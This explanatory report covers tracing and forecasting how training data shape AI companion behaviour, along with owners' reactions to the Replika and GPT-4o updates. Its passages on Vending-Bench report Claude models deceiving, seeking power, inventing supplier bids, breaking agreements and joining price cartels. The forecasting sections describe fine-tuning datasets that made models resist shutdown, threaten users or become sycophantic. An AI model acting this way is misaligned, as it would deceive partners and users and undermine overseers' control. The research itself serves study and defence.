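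By contrast, the most influential passages for a model with 810 million weights shared phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing" without a bishop, and another was about an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing". When the assistant planned a paperclip factory as a superintelligent agent, a passage that repeated the word "paper" over and over was highly influential for the small model, while the most influential passages for the large model were almost all articles on the dangers of powerful AI.

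Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the replies in the training text, and influence was spread over many passages. They concluded that the large model was imitating such characters' behaviour at a fairly abstract level. By analogy, a companion that begs its owner to stay may have learned this from stories about human lovers that never mention a chatbot. A developer who searched the training data for begging chatbots would not find those stories.

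A passage had much less influence when the words matching the reply came before the words matching the prompt. This held even for translations, where putting the Chinese text before the English usually cut the influence on an English-to-Chinese translation at least tenfold. A novel in which a friend offers comfort before anyone has mentioned the divorce may therefore have little influence on how a companion AI replies to a user who mentions one.

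These results cover only pretraining. The assistant was also fine-tuned, but the calculation left that stage out, so the study can't show whether the fine-tuning data made the assistant more or less likely to talk this way.

### How researchers check an attribution

A list of influential passages can look convincing and still be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and fine-tuning that may not have converged. Most basically, they objected that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

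Since then, researchers have relied more on checks that involve retraining models. The most common is the linear datamodeling score. In the version in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), the researchers train 100 small language models from scratch, each on a random half of the data. For each half, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict how the model trained on it will do on a particular test text. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the results, so 1 means the method put all the models in the right order.

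Chance makes this check too harsh. If retraining on the same half of the data gives different results from run to run, even a perfect method will get some of the order wrong. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise. Researchers can also reduce it by retraining more times. *Bergson* (2026), a free software library, compares four attribution methods using 400 retrainings of GPT-2. Its scores for three of the methods, including the one Grosse and colleagues used, were comparable to previously published scores.

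Other checks use facts whose source in the training data is known. Ordinary text search often used to beat attribution methods on these checks, because a question and its source tend to share words. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted consistent errors in the training data so that shared words no longer revealed the source, and attribution methods then did better than search. They also did best in retraining tests, where removing the examples they picked out changed the model's answers the most.

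*DataDignity* (2026) reports some of the strongest results of this kind. Averaged over nine models, its best method had a recall of 77.2% within its first ten guesses at the source, compared with 55.7% for the best of eleven search methods. On questions with disguised wording, recall fell to 44.4%, only about 5 points ahead of search. All the methods did badly on indirect questions. Owners rarely quote the text a companion learned from, so their conversations are probably closer to these harder cases. Finding a known source is also easier than explaining a tone of voice, which has no single source.

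For habits such as sycophancy and possessiveness, the most relevant check of attribution methods is *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). It tests three methods on questions of grammar and fact, using small models retrained on controlled selections of data. The examples that the methods scored highly were relevant on average, but some did not contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and how they were relevant differed between the two settings.

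A high score is therefore a reason to suspect an example, but the developer should retrain without the suspected examples before concluding that they caused the behaviour. Few studies do this with long replies. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did so for generated prose, removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring examples and retraining from scratch, but only for four test passages.

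Ratings need a slightly different method, because each training example is a pair of replies. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares changes in a model's internal activity with the differences between preferred and rejected replies. It first groups these changes to find unwanted behaviours nobody had thought to look for, then traces them to particular pairs. The researchers found a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted and that arose from ordinary preference training on a broad public dataset. A companion developer with millions of thumbs-up ratings would presumably want a similar method. A coarser option is to test the model after each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy.

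### The training that Anthropic left out of Claude Opus 4.8

Companies rarely say which of their training data caused a problem. Anthropic did so in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026. That model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in withstanding other AI agents that try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

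The behaviour had shown up in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had used deception and sought power to make money. Andon Labs found no such cases with Opus 4.8. That model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models.

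Anthropic writes that it monitors and investigates how different training environments affect alignment, but it doesn't name the method it used to identify the cause of the dishonesty or estimate how much of it came from this training. It also doesn't say when it identified the cause, so it is unclear whether it knew before it released Opus 4.7. The better behaviour of Opus 4.8 fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models may differ in other ways. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the business material would be a much better test. Anthropic may have trained such a copy, but it has not published a comparison.

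Removing the training made Opus 4.8 fall for scams more easily and negotiate worse deals. Both models started the simulated year with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the setting called High, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787 respectively.

The loss may extend beyond business. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads while working contains hostile instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that the missing practice against adversaries is the cause. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic does not make the connection.

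The improvement in honesty didn't last in later models. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, while inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with its rivals. Anthropic had said it was working on business training that would keep the model ethical, but it is not publicly known whether these two models received any.

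A companion developer could face the same choice. If training a companion to resist manipulative users also taught it to manipulate them, removing that training might make it easier to bully.

### Odd habits from blocks of training data

Opus 4.7's dishonesty seems to have come from training that was obviously related to it, but many odd habits have less obvious origins. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such habits often arise because developers assemble training data in blocks, each meant to teach one thing. If the requests in a coding block happen to use formal language, the model may learn to answer formal language with code.

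The team first built a search tool called SURF to find such habits. It combines features of prompts, such as "mentions a medical problem" or "asks for a yes or no", and has one model write prompts with those features. A second model scores the replies for a chosen fault. The next round more often uses the features that produced the worst replies.

SURF found faults in all the commercial models the team tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. When a user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying, the model treated the message as an amusing riddle about a donkey. Such a response would be a serious failure in a companion, since a large part of its job is to recognise distress.

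One of the faults the team searched for was concentrating on a task and ignoring signs of the user's other needs, such as distress. The search produced 75 prompts for each commercial model, and the share that triggered this fault ranged from 12% for Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the search looked for the worst cases, these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see the fault. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the fault did not depend on one particular phrasing.

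Tracing the habits to data requires access to the data. Murray and colleagues could therefore do it only for Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published its training sets. Their second tool, TURF, works in these steps:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of every reply.
2. Given a faulty reply, TURF picks out the feature that makes it faulty, such as unrequested code.
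3. It finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions among the training replies.
4. It counts which features the prompts for those replies have in common, and checks which of them the user's prompt shares.

When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code, formal and elaborate vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models. The source was 220 prompts about the model's identity, out of 940,000.

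These counts show only that a feature and a habit occur together, so the team retrained the model to test for a cause. Tülu 3's training data included about 250 prompts such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with replies that correctly rejected the premise. The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training on fewer questions with false premises, or adding questions with true premises and correct answers, made these wrong denials less common.

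The 250 prompts came from a larger dataset. Leaving out the rest of it, about 11,000 examples of pushing back against users, also lowered the general rate of denials, so part of the habit came from an interaction between blocks of data. A developer who adds a block of examples to make a companion less sycophantic could end up with a companion that contradicts its owner's true memories, and might not find the cause by examining that block alone.

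The team traced habits only to the fine-tuning data, although later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken them. It also tested only single replies. TURF depends on features that a language model can describe, so it would probably have missed the number sequences that passed on a liking for owls in the subliminal learning experiments.

### When memory and character text are part of the cause

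All these methods hold the context fixed and examine the effect of the training data. A companion's reply depends on both, and their effects cannot simply be added together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner's memory store contains the note "is afraid of being alone" and the training data includes a block of possessive romance. With both present, the possessive reply has a probability of 30%. If either is missing, the probability is 2%. Deleting the note therefore lowers the probability by 28 points, and so does retraining without the romance. The two effects total 56 points, more than the reply's entire probability, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the blame belongs to the training data.

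An influence function would rank the romance highly in this case because the calculation uses a context that contains the note. For an owner without that note, the gradients would be different, and the ranking might be too. A developer would have to repeat the calculation for many combinations of memories and character descriptions to learn whether the romance is a general problem or affects only a few owners.

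Behaviour is also harder to trace in long conversations. If a companion was already possessive on Monday, tracing Tuesday's reply would mostly explain why the model continues in the same manner. To find out how the possessiveness began, the developer would have to go back to Monday's reply. Training also affected what was saved in the memory store's note, because a language model wrote it, possibly a different one from the model that writes the replies.

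Tracing a behaviour back to its data requires the exact context, the weights and the training data, and for many companions no single party has all three. For Replika, Luka holds the memories and conversations, while the outside companies that provide models hold the weights. A user can delete a memory that the app shows her and see whether the reply changes, but she can't test the effect of the training data.

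## How well developers can predict the effects of training data

Tracing a behaviour back to its data helps only after a model has misbehaved, as with Claude Opus 4.7 and its business training. A companion developer would rather know in advance how a new set of conversations will affect a model. Having people read a sample is an unreliable way to find out, because even people who train models professionally are poor at guessing the side effects.

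Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested 25 machine-learning researchers. The team, from the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, had collected 6,575 datasets that mostly look like ordinary training data. Each contains about 150 prompts and replies. Fine-tuning a small model on one of these datasets makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as giving instructions for self-harm, threatening the user, resisting shutdown or acting distressed.

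Each researcher read nine datasets and chose, from the list of eight, the behaviour they thought each dataset would cause. One dataset was an easy attention check, and the team dropped four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 guesses about 64 datasets, and 63% of the guesses were right.

Random guessing would have scored 50% on this test, because many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and the team accepted any of them as a right answer. When only the intended behaviour counted, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

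OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same datasets, or 57% if only the intended behaviour counts as correct. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually predicted that the trained model would resist shutdown, which 67% of the datasets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did, so the 57% is better evidence of skill than the 86%. It is still more than four times the score expected by chance.

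The researchers do not seem to have been careless. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and their guesses were more often right when they felt more confident. A developer might read for longer. Ordinary data may also be easier to judge, because the team had searched for datasets whose effects AI auditors would miss. But the researchers knew, as a developer would not, that every dataset had a side effect from a short list.

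A model fine-tuned on one dataset of everyday questions and answers responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Anyone reading the data would have had little reason to expect this, because it had nothing to do with distress and an AI judge rated it as natural as real training data. In a companion, the habit could make an owner reluctant to complain.

### Trying the data on another model

A developer who can't predict the data's effects by reading it could first train a small, cheap model on it. Ye and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned five other models on every dataset. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion weights. Of the datasets, 72% made the intended behaviour more common in all five. The share ranged from 55% for a behaviour concerning drunk driving to 85% for answering as if it were the 19th century.

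A trial run is less reliable for the effects that readers of the data are most likely to miss. Effects that AI auditors had correctly predicted from a dataset appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that none of the auditors had predicted.

These percentages may also include some general effects of fine-tuning, because Ye and colleagues compared each model before and after training, without comparing it to a copy trained on neutral data. They think so many datasets caused resistance to shutdown because training made the model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving disclaimers or stock refusals. Almost any fine-tuning might have that effect.

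The experiment also began with datasets that had already changed one model, so it shows how often an effect in a small model recurs in others. It does not show how often a dataset that seems safe in a small model causes problems in a larger one, which a cautious developer would most want to know.

Some effects disappeared when the team fine-tuned a model on the same dataset again. One trial run is therefore not enough to predict a dataset's effects, even if the developer uses the model it plans to release.

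### Forecasting a named fault

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the problem developers face. The forecaster gets a model, a dataset and a fault, such as sycophancy or deception, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the fault more common. The team wrote over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, and found the answers by fine-tuning the models.

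It measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a financial adviser wants to hear that putting all his savings into high-risk investments is bold and smart, and one of the four answers congratulates him. A fault counted as more common only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless training data caused in the same model. The second condition excludes the general effects of fine-tuning that may have inflated the results of Ye and colleagues.

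To make the test realistic, the team held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so the forecasters had to predict how unfamiliar data would affect a stronger model. The fault became more common in about 22% of the test cases.

The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the fault became more common than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

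| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.653 |
| Open model trained on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four extra signals | 0.785 |
| Statistical formula with the same four signals | 0.801 |

Without the extra signals, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time on a version of the test where half the answers were yes, which is no better than chance. It did far better in the study by Ye and colleagues, probably because the task there was easier. In that study, it had to pick a behaviour from a list, and every dataset caused at least one of them. Here it had to judge whether one particular fault would become more common.

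The four signals that helped so much are:

- *α*, how often the fault became more common in earlier training runs;
- *γ*, how coherently the dataset pushes towards this fault, as judged by language models that inspect it;
- *B*, the highest such score for any of the faults;
- *b*, how often the model already shows the fault before training.

The formula turns them into a probability with the same curve that converts a reward model's scores into preferences:

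$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)}}$$

The team fitted the weights *w* to earlier cases. The formula depends mostly on *B*, which suggests that it predicts whether a dataset will cause harm better than it predicts which fault will result.

The formula's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%. Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant guess, with an average squared error of 0.206.

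A developer would still find the best forecaster frustrating to use. It was right 69.7% of the time on questions where half the answers were yes. If it had the same error rate on yes and no answers, in 100 ordinary cases it would flag about 15 of the 22 real problems and raise about 24 false alarms.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to companions. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and the team wrote many of the datasets to cause particular faults or mixed faulty replies into real data. Chen and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the method works for ratings. Choosing a flattering answer from four options is very different from slowly giving in to an owner over months of conversation.

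### Persona vectors

Forecasters that read the training text can miss signals with no visible meaning, such as the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another. Developers can instead examine how the data affect a model's internal activity.

One way is to find a direction for a trait by subtracting averages, as with the Assistant Axis. For jealousy, the developer would use jealous and neutral replies to the same prompts. The resulting direction *v* is often called a **persona vector**, after a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and others. To score a new reply, the developer measures how far the model's activity on it, *h*, extends along the direction:

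$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If the jealousy direction is (3, 4), its length is 5, and a reply with activity (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2. Suppose replies in a new dataset score 2 on average, while the model's own replies to the same prompts score 0.5 on average. Training makes the dataset's replies more probable, so the developer should expect the model to become more jealous.

Mukherjee and colleagues cite the persona vectors paper as evidence that shifts along such a direction can predict changes in behaviour. But the method can detect a trait only if somebody has computed a direction for it, and it works only as well as that direction separates the trait from others. If all the jealous replies used to compute *v* are also affectionate, an affectionate dataset may also get a high score for jealousy.

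### Simulating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the trait direction. They run the training examples through an untrained model (one not yet fine-tuned on them), average its internal activity, and add a multiple of that average while the same model answers test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \bar{h}_{\text{data}}$$

Here *a* is the model's activity on a test question, and α, which is unrelated to the signal above, sets the strength. If the altered model starts to name pandas as its favourite animal, the forecast is that training on the data would have a similar effect. The forecast is plausible because Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning largely copies a steering vector into the student's weights.

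The team tested it on data that favoured pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City but seemed unrelated to them. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
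| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general probably caused the drop. Adding an average does not seem to reproduce this drop.

Even the good forecasts are less reliable than they look. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction, but a developer can't know which value is best before training the model. The choice matters because, in tests with small samples of the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 cut the forecast from around 20% to less than 12%, and in one case to zero. At high values of α, the model's answers became repetitive nonsense.

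The method used roughly a fifth of the computing time of actual training. For Qwen3-14B, it took about seven and a half minutes on one GPU, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for training. At that scale, a developer would probably do better to train the model and test it. The savings would matter more for a long training run, but the largest model in these experiments had only 32 billion weights. The forecast for that model was again too low, at 23.2% for pandas compared with 63.4% after training.

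Wang and colleagues also note that every example in their datasets carried the hidden preference. A companion developer is more likely to have a few odd conversations among thousands of normal ones, and averaging would dilute the signal from the odd ones.

### What preferred replies have in common

Ratings data are easier to examine in one respect, because each pair of responses contains a comparison. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used these comparisons to forecast what preference training would teach a model.

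They relied on a **sparse autoencoder**, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Ideally, each feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as apologies or religious language. If a feature is more active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones, training should strengthen it. The researchers grouped similar features and calculated, for a given kind of prompt,

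$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{this kind of prompt}} - \bar{u}_{\text{all other prompts}}$$

where *u* is how much more active the group of features is in the preferred reply than in the rejected one.

For example, if features for taking the user's side are 0.30 more active in the preferred replies to messages about break-ups and 0.05 more active in those to other messages, then Δ is 0.25. The forecast is that the model will learn to side with people who are breaking up. The subtraction is useful because preferred replies may activate more features simply by being longer.

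The researchers tested their forecasts on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public preference dataset. They scored the forecasts using R², the share of the variation in the results that a forecast accounts for, where 1 is perfect. R² was 0.9 for forecasts about groups of response features across the data and 0.58 for forecasts tied to particular kinds of prompt.

The lower figure is probably more relevant to companions. The kinds of prompt in question often made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Messages about self-harm or divorce could be similarly rare in a company's data, but a bad reply to one would matter far more than a change in formatting.

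The search found problems that nobody had planted. Dolci contains pairs in which the preferred reply helps with an unsafe request, and after preference training, the model scored lower on a safety test. It also agreed more readily with users' speculative ideas about physics.

However, R² was calculated on prompts from Dolci itself, so it mainly measures how well the method predicts behaviour on subjects in the training data. The safety test is some evidence that the forecasts also work on other subjects, but it doesn't show that the method could have predicted an effect as remote from the training data as hostility after training on insecure code.

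### How far a known trait will spread

Predicting which trait will appear is difficult. Developers sometimes face an easier problem, when they already know that their data teach a trait and want to predict how far it will spread. For example, a developer who has trained a companion to flatter people about their legal troubles may want to know how often it will flatter them about money.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a simple formula often answers this well. It uses the probit transform, which replaces a percentage with a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. After this conversion, the rate outside the training subject lies close to a straight line:

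$$z_{\text{out}} = a + b\, z_{\text{in}}$$

Here *z*ᵢₙ is the transformed rate in the training subject and *z*ₒᵤₜ is the transformed rate in another subject. Each pair of subjects has its own *a* and *b*.

Suppose *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.8. If the trained model gives unsafe advice on half of all medical questions, *z*ᵢₙ is 0 and *z*ₒᵤₜ is −0.5, which converts back to an unsafe-advice rate of 31% on the other subject. If it gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions, *z*ᵢₙ is about 1 and *z*ₒᵤₜ is about 0.3, which converts back to a rate of 62%.

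The researchers fitted such lines to five models with 7 to 14 billion weights, trained in many different ways, and tested how well a line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth. The predictions were very good for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and rougher for unsafe advice (0.67). Some models departed from the common line. For example, after training on bad advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3 had a slope *b* of only 0.16 for medical questions, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

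The developer has to train the model to measure *z*ᵢₙ, so this method can't forecast the effects of the data before training. But once she has fitted the line on a few cheap models, she can measure flattery in one subject and estimate it in another, which can save a lot of testing. The work covered only two traits and advice on a handful of subjects, and nobody seems to have fitted such lines for jealousy or clinginess.

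### Training only the late layers

The straight line also explains why some common precautions help less than expected. Developers often restrain fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), using weight decay (which discourages large weights), or training only a small set of added weights. In these experiments, such choices mostly moved a model along the same line, reducing unsafe advice in other subjects mainly by making the model learn less in the training subject.

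Changing which layers were trained had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. When they trained on medical advice and tested advice about do-it-yourself repairs, the slope *b* was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice.

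In the invented example, if training late layers cut *b* to 0.5 and left *a* unchanged, a rate of 84% in the training subject would predict 50% elsewhere instead of 62%. A rate of 50% would still predict 31%. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model has learned the trait well, as the researchers also found.

For sycophancy, the choice of which layers the researchers trained made little difference. The lines for early and late layers nearly coincided, and both were close to *z*ₒᵤₜ = *z*ᵢₙ, so flattery was about as common in other subjects as in the training subject. The researchers suggest that, for this trait, the model behaves in other subjects as if they had been part of the training data.

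Flattery was the easiest trait to predict and the hardest to contain, and it probably matters most for companions. A developer who wants a companion to praise its owner's cooking but question the owner's medical theories can't rely on training the late layers. It would work better to include examples of both praise and questioning, as in the dataset with different tones for different subjects.

It is unclear why late layers limit the spread of unsafe advice. The explanation can't simply be that the trait is located in the early layers, because adding a direction for unsafe advice to the model's activity had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the choice of layer had no consistent effect on how far the behaviour spread.

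### Acting on a forecast

The most direct response to a forecast of unwanted effects is to remove the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues built a filter that reads each example alongside the forecast and the reasons for it. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter.

On the multiple-choice tests, filtering this way produced the smallest increase in faults for all four models, though it tied with an ordinary AI filter on one of them. Deleting half the conversations at random was the worst option for three of the four. But the filter had mixed results when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, so it is not certain that it chose the right ones.

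An automated audit using open-ended conversations gave a weaker result. With GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and by 0.13 without it, and the margins of error overlapped.

A developer may want to keep the examples, perhaps because they also teach something useful. **Steering during training** is meant to allow this. The developer adds the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards.

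Steering a model towards a fault during training can prevent it from learning that fault. Suppose a model's jealousy score is 1 and the training replies score 3. Ordinary training would adjust the weights until the model's score approached 3. If steering adds 2 during training, the score is already 3, so the jealousy in the examples doesn't change the weights. When the developer removes the steering, the score returns to 1. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction for the same purpose.

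A third option, **reward shaping**, changes the score in preference training:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

If *s* measures how jealous a reply is, jealous replies lose some of their reward. The developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty.

Bhalla and colleagues compared these methods by planting traits in the training data. They altered the data for 5% of the prompts in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so that the replies showed one of five traits, including cheerfulness, conflict avoidance and a habit of mentioning goblins. This was enough to teach the traits, and the model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in half of its answers to one set of tests.

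Steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping all reduced the traits substantially, though not equally for every trait. Leaving individual tokens out of the training was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, probably because they are spread over a whole reply rather than confined to a single word like "goblin".

The researchers knew which trait they had planted and could compute a clean direction for it. Their theory also assumes that the traits in the data are independent, which is doubtful for a companion. A developer might want to keep the cheerfulness and remove the conflict avoidance, but if the two usually occur together, steering against the conflict avoidance could also weaken the cheerfulness.

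### Faults that nobody has listed

Developers can forecast a fault, compute its direction or fit a line for its spread only if somebody has thought of the fault first. The eight behaviours in the study by Ye and colleagues, for example, did not include possessiveness or clinginess.

That team ran one test without a list. Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and wrote down four side effects that training on it might have. A judge found that at least one of the four matched the intended behaviour for 81% of the datasets. Some guesses for the other 19% may have been right about another behaviour that the dataset caused. This is encouraging, but every dataset in the collection had a side effect. On ordinary data, the same procedure could produce four warnings about every harmless dataset, and the study did not measure how often it would.

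Comparing preferred and rejected replies produces a ranking of the features that differ most between them, so developers don't need a list of faults to check for. But someone still has to recognise problems in the ranking. A companion developer might think a feature labelled "expresses devotion" is desirable, even if the replies with that feature discourage owners from seeing their friends.

Chen and colleagues propose using their signal for general harm to forecast whether a dataset will cause a fault of any kind. To test this, they would leave some faults out when fitting the formula, then check whether it still flagged datasets that caused them. These warnings would tell the developer which datasets were suspect, but the developer would still have to train a model on a flagged dataset and talk to that model at length to find out what was wrong.

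## What owners can foresee and control

An owner has less information than a developer, who can read new training data and run a trial before release. She usually learns about a new model from the way her companion talks. She mostly controls text in the context, which affects the companion's behaviour quickly, while her ratings affect it slowly, if at all.

| What the owner does | When it can take effect | What can stop it from working |
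|---|---|---|
| Edits the character description | The next reply | Habits from training, or a long chat in which the character fades |
| Edits or regenerates a reply | The next reply | A new chat, unless the software saves the edit |
| Deletes a saved memory | The next reply | A copy of the same fact in another store or in recent messages |
| Rates a reply | The developer's next training run | The developer may not use it, and other people's ratings may outweigh it |
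| Opts out of training, if the app allows it | The next training set | Nothing she does can undo earlier training |

When Chai received 700,000 star ratings a day, a user who rated 20 replies a day would have supplied one in every 35,000. Her ratings would have more influence on subjects that few other people rated, but she can't find out which subjects those are.

She can't change the weights, the training data, other users' ratings or the developer's own instructions. She also can't postpone an update.

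### The same memory under a new model

When a developer replaces the model, the owner's memories and character description can stay the same. In the notation used earlier, θ changes but *c* does not, so the same text may produce different behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion either comforts its owner or gives her practical advice. Without any description or memories, the old model does each half the time, so the log odds of comfort are 0. Her description and memories add 2, so the companion comforts her 88% of the time. The new model leans towards advice, so it starts at −1.5, and the same text has only 0.8 times the effect, adding 1.6. The total is 0.1, so the companion now comforts her 52% of the time, even though nothing in her memory tab has changed.

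She could write a stronger description to compensate, but she would have to find the right strength by trial and error.

Owners also report changes when no update seems to have happened. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found such reports in 22% of discussions about models. The company may have changed something without announcing it, or the memory software may have retrieved different notes.

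Chance can also cause an apparent change, because the software picks each token at random. Suppose a companion uses a pet name in 70% of its replies, and the owner counts pet names in ten replies before a suspected update and ten after it. Even if nothing has changed, the counts will differ by three or more 22% of the time. With a hundred replies on each side, a gap of 30 would be strong evidence of a change, though the owner still wouldn't know the cause.

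### Replika's update of February 2023

In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, Luka abruptly removed erotic role-play from Replika. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy.

The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that, after the change, certain words triggered corporate-sounding scripts, sometimes with a legal tone. This suggests that at least part of the change came from software around the model, such as a filter that inserted prepared text, rather than from retraining. An owner could hardly have told from the replies which was responsible, and editing her companion's memories would not have removed a filter.

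After Replika's February 2023 update, some owners described their companions as "lobotomized". *Me and My Bot* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "It's hurting like hell." It also quotes Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledging that "after the February update, your Replika changed". In March, Replika's developer, Luka, let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version. The app had previously offered no setting for this, and newer customers did not get the choice.

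Accidental changes can also hurt owners. In the posts that Henriksen and colleagues collected in May 2024, owners reported feeling betrayed or abandoned after bugs as well as after new restrictions.

### How owners reacted to two updates

In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction to the Replika update and compared it with the reaction to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had announced the replacement in advance, and it reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic.

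The team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the two updates. A language model labelled the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reports that the share in Replika communities stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days.

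El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives the rise in sadness as 2.67 standard deviations for Replika and 1.41 for ChatGPT. Values this large probably come from comparing daily averages, which vary much less than single posts, so they don't mean a typical owner's sadness rose by that much.

Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas points out that these terms are markers in language, not clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users.

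The people posting may also have changed. An update can bring upset owners to a forum they had never used, while contented ones have little reason to write. The share of negative posts would then rise even if no individual owner felt worse. The difference between the two apps is also hard to interpret. Luka removed a feature without warning, whereas OpenAI announced a new model, so the cause could be the surprise, the lost feature or the closer relationships people have on Replika.

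The team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants. In the main one, Replika users imagined losing their companion and expected to mourn it more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) adds that they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed. This supports the idea that owners experience a loss and not just poor service, although people may be bad at predicting their own grief.

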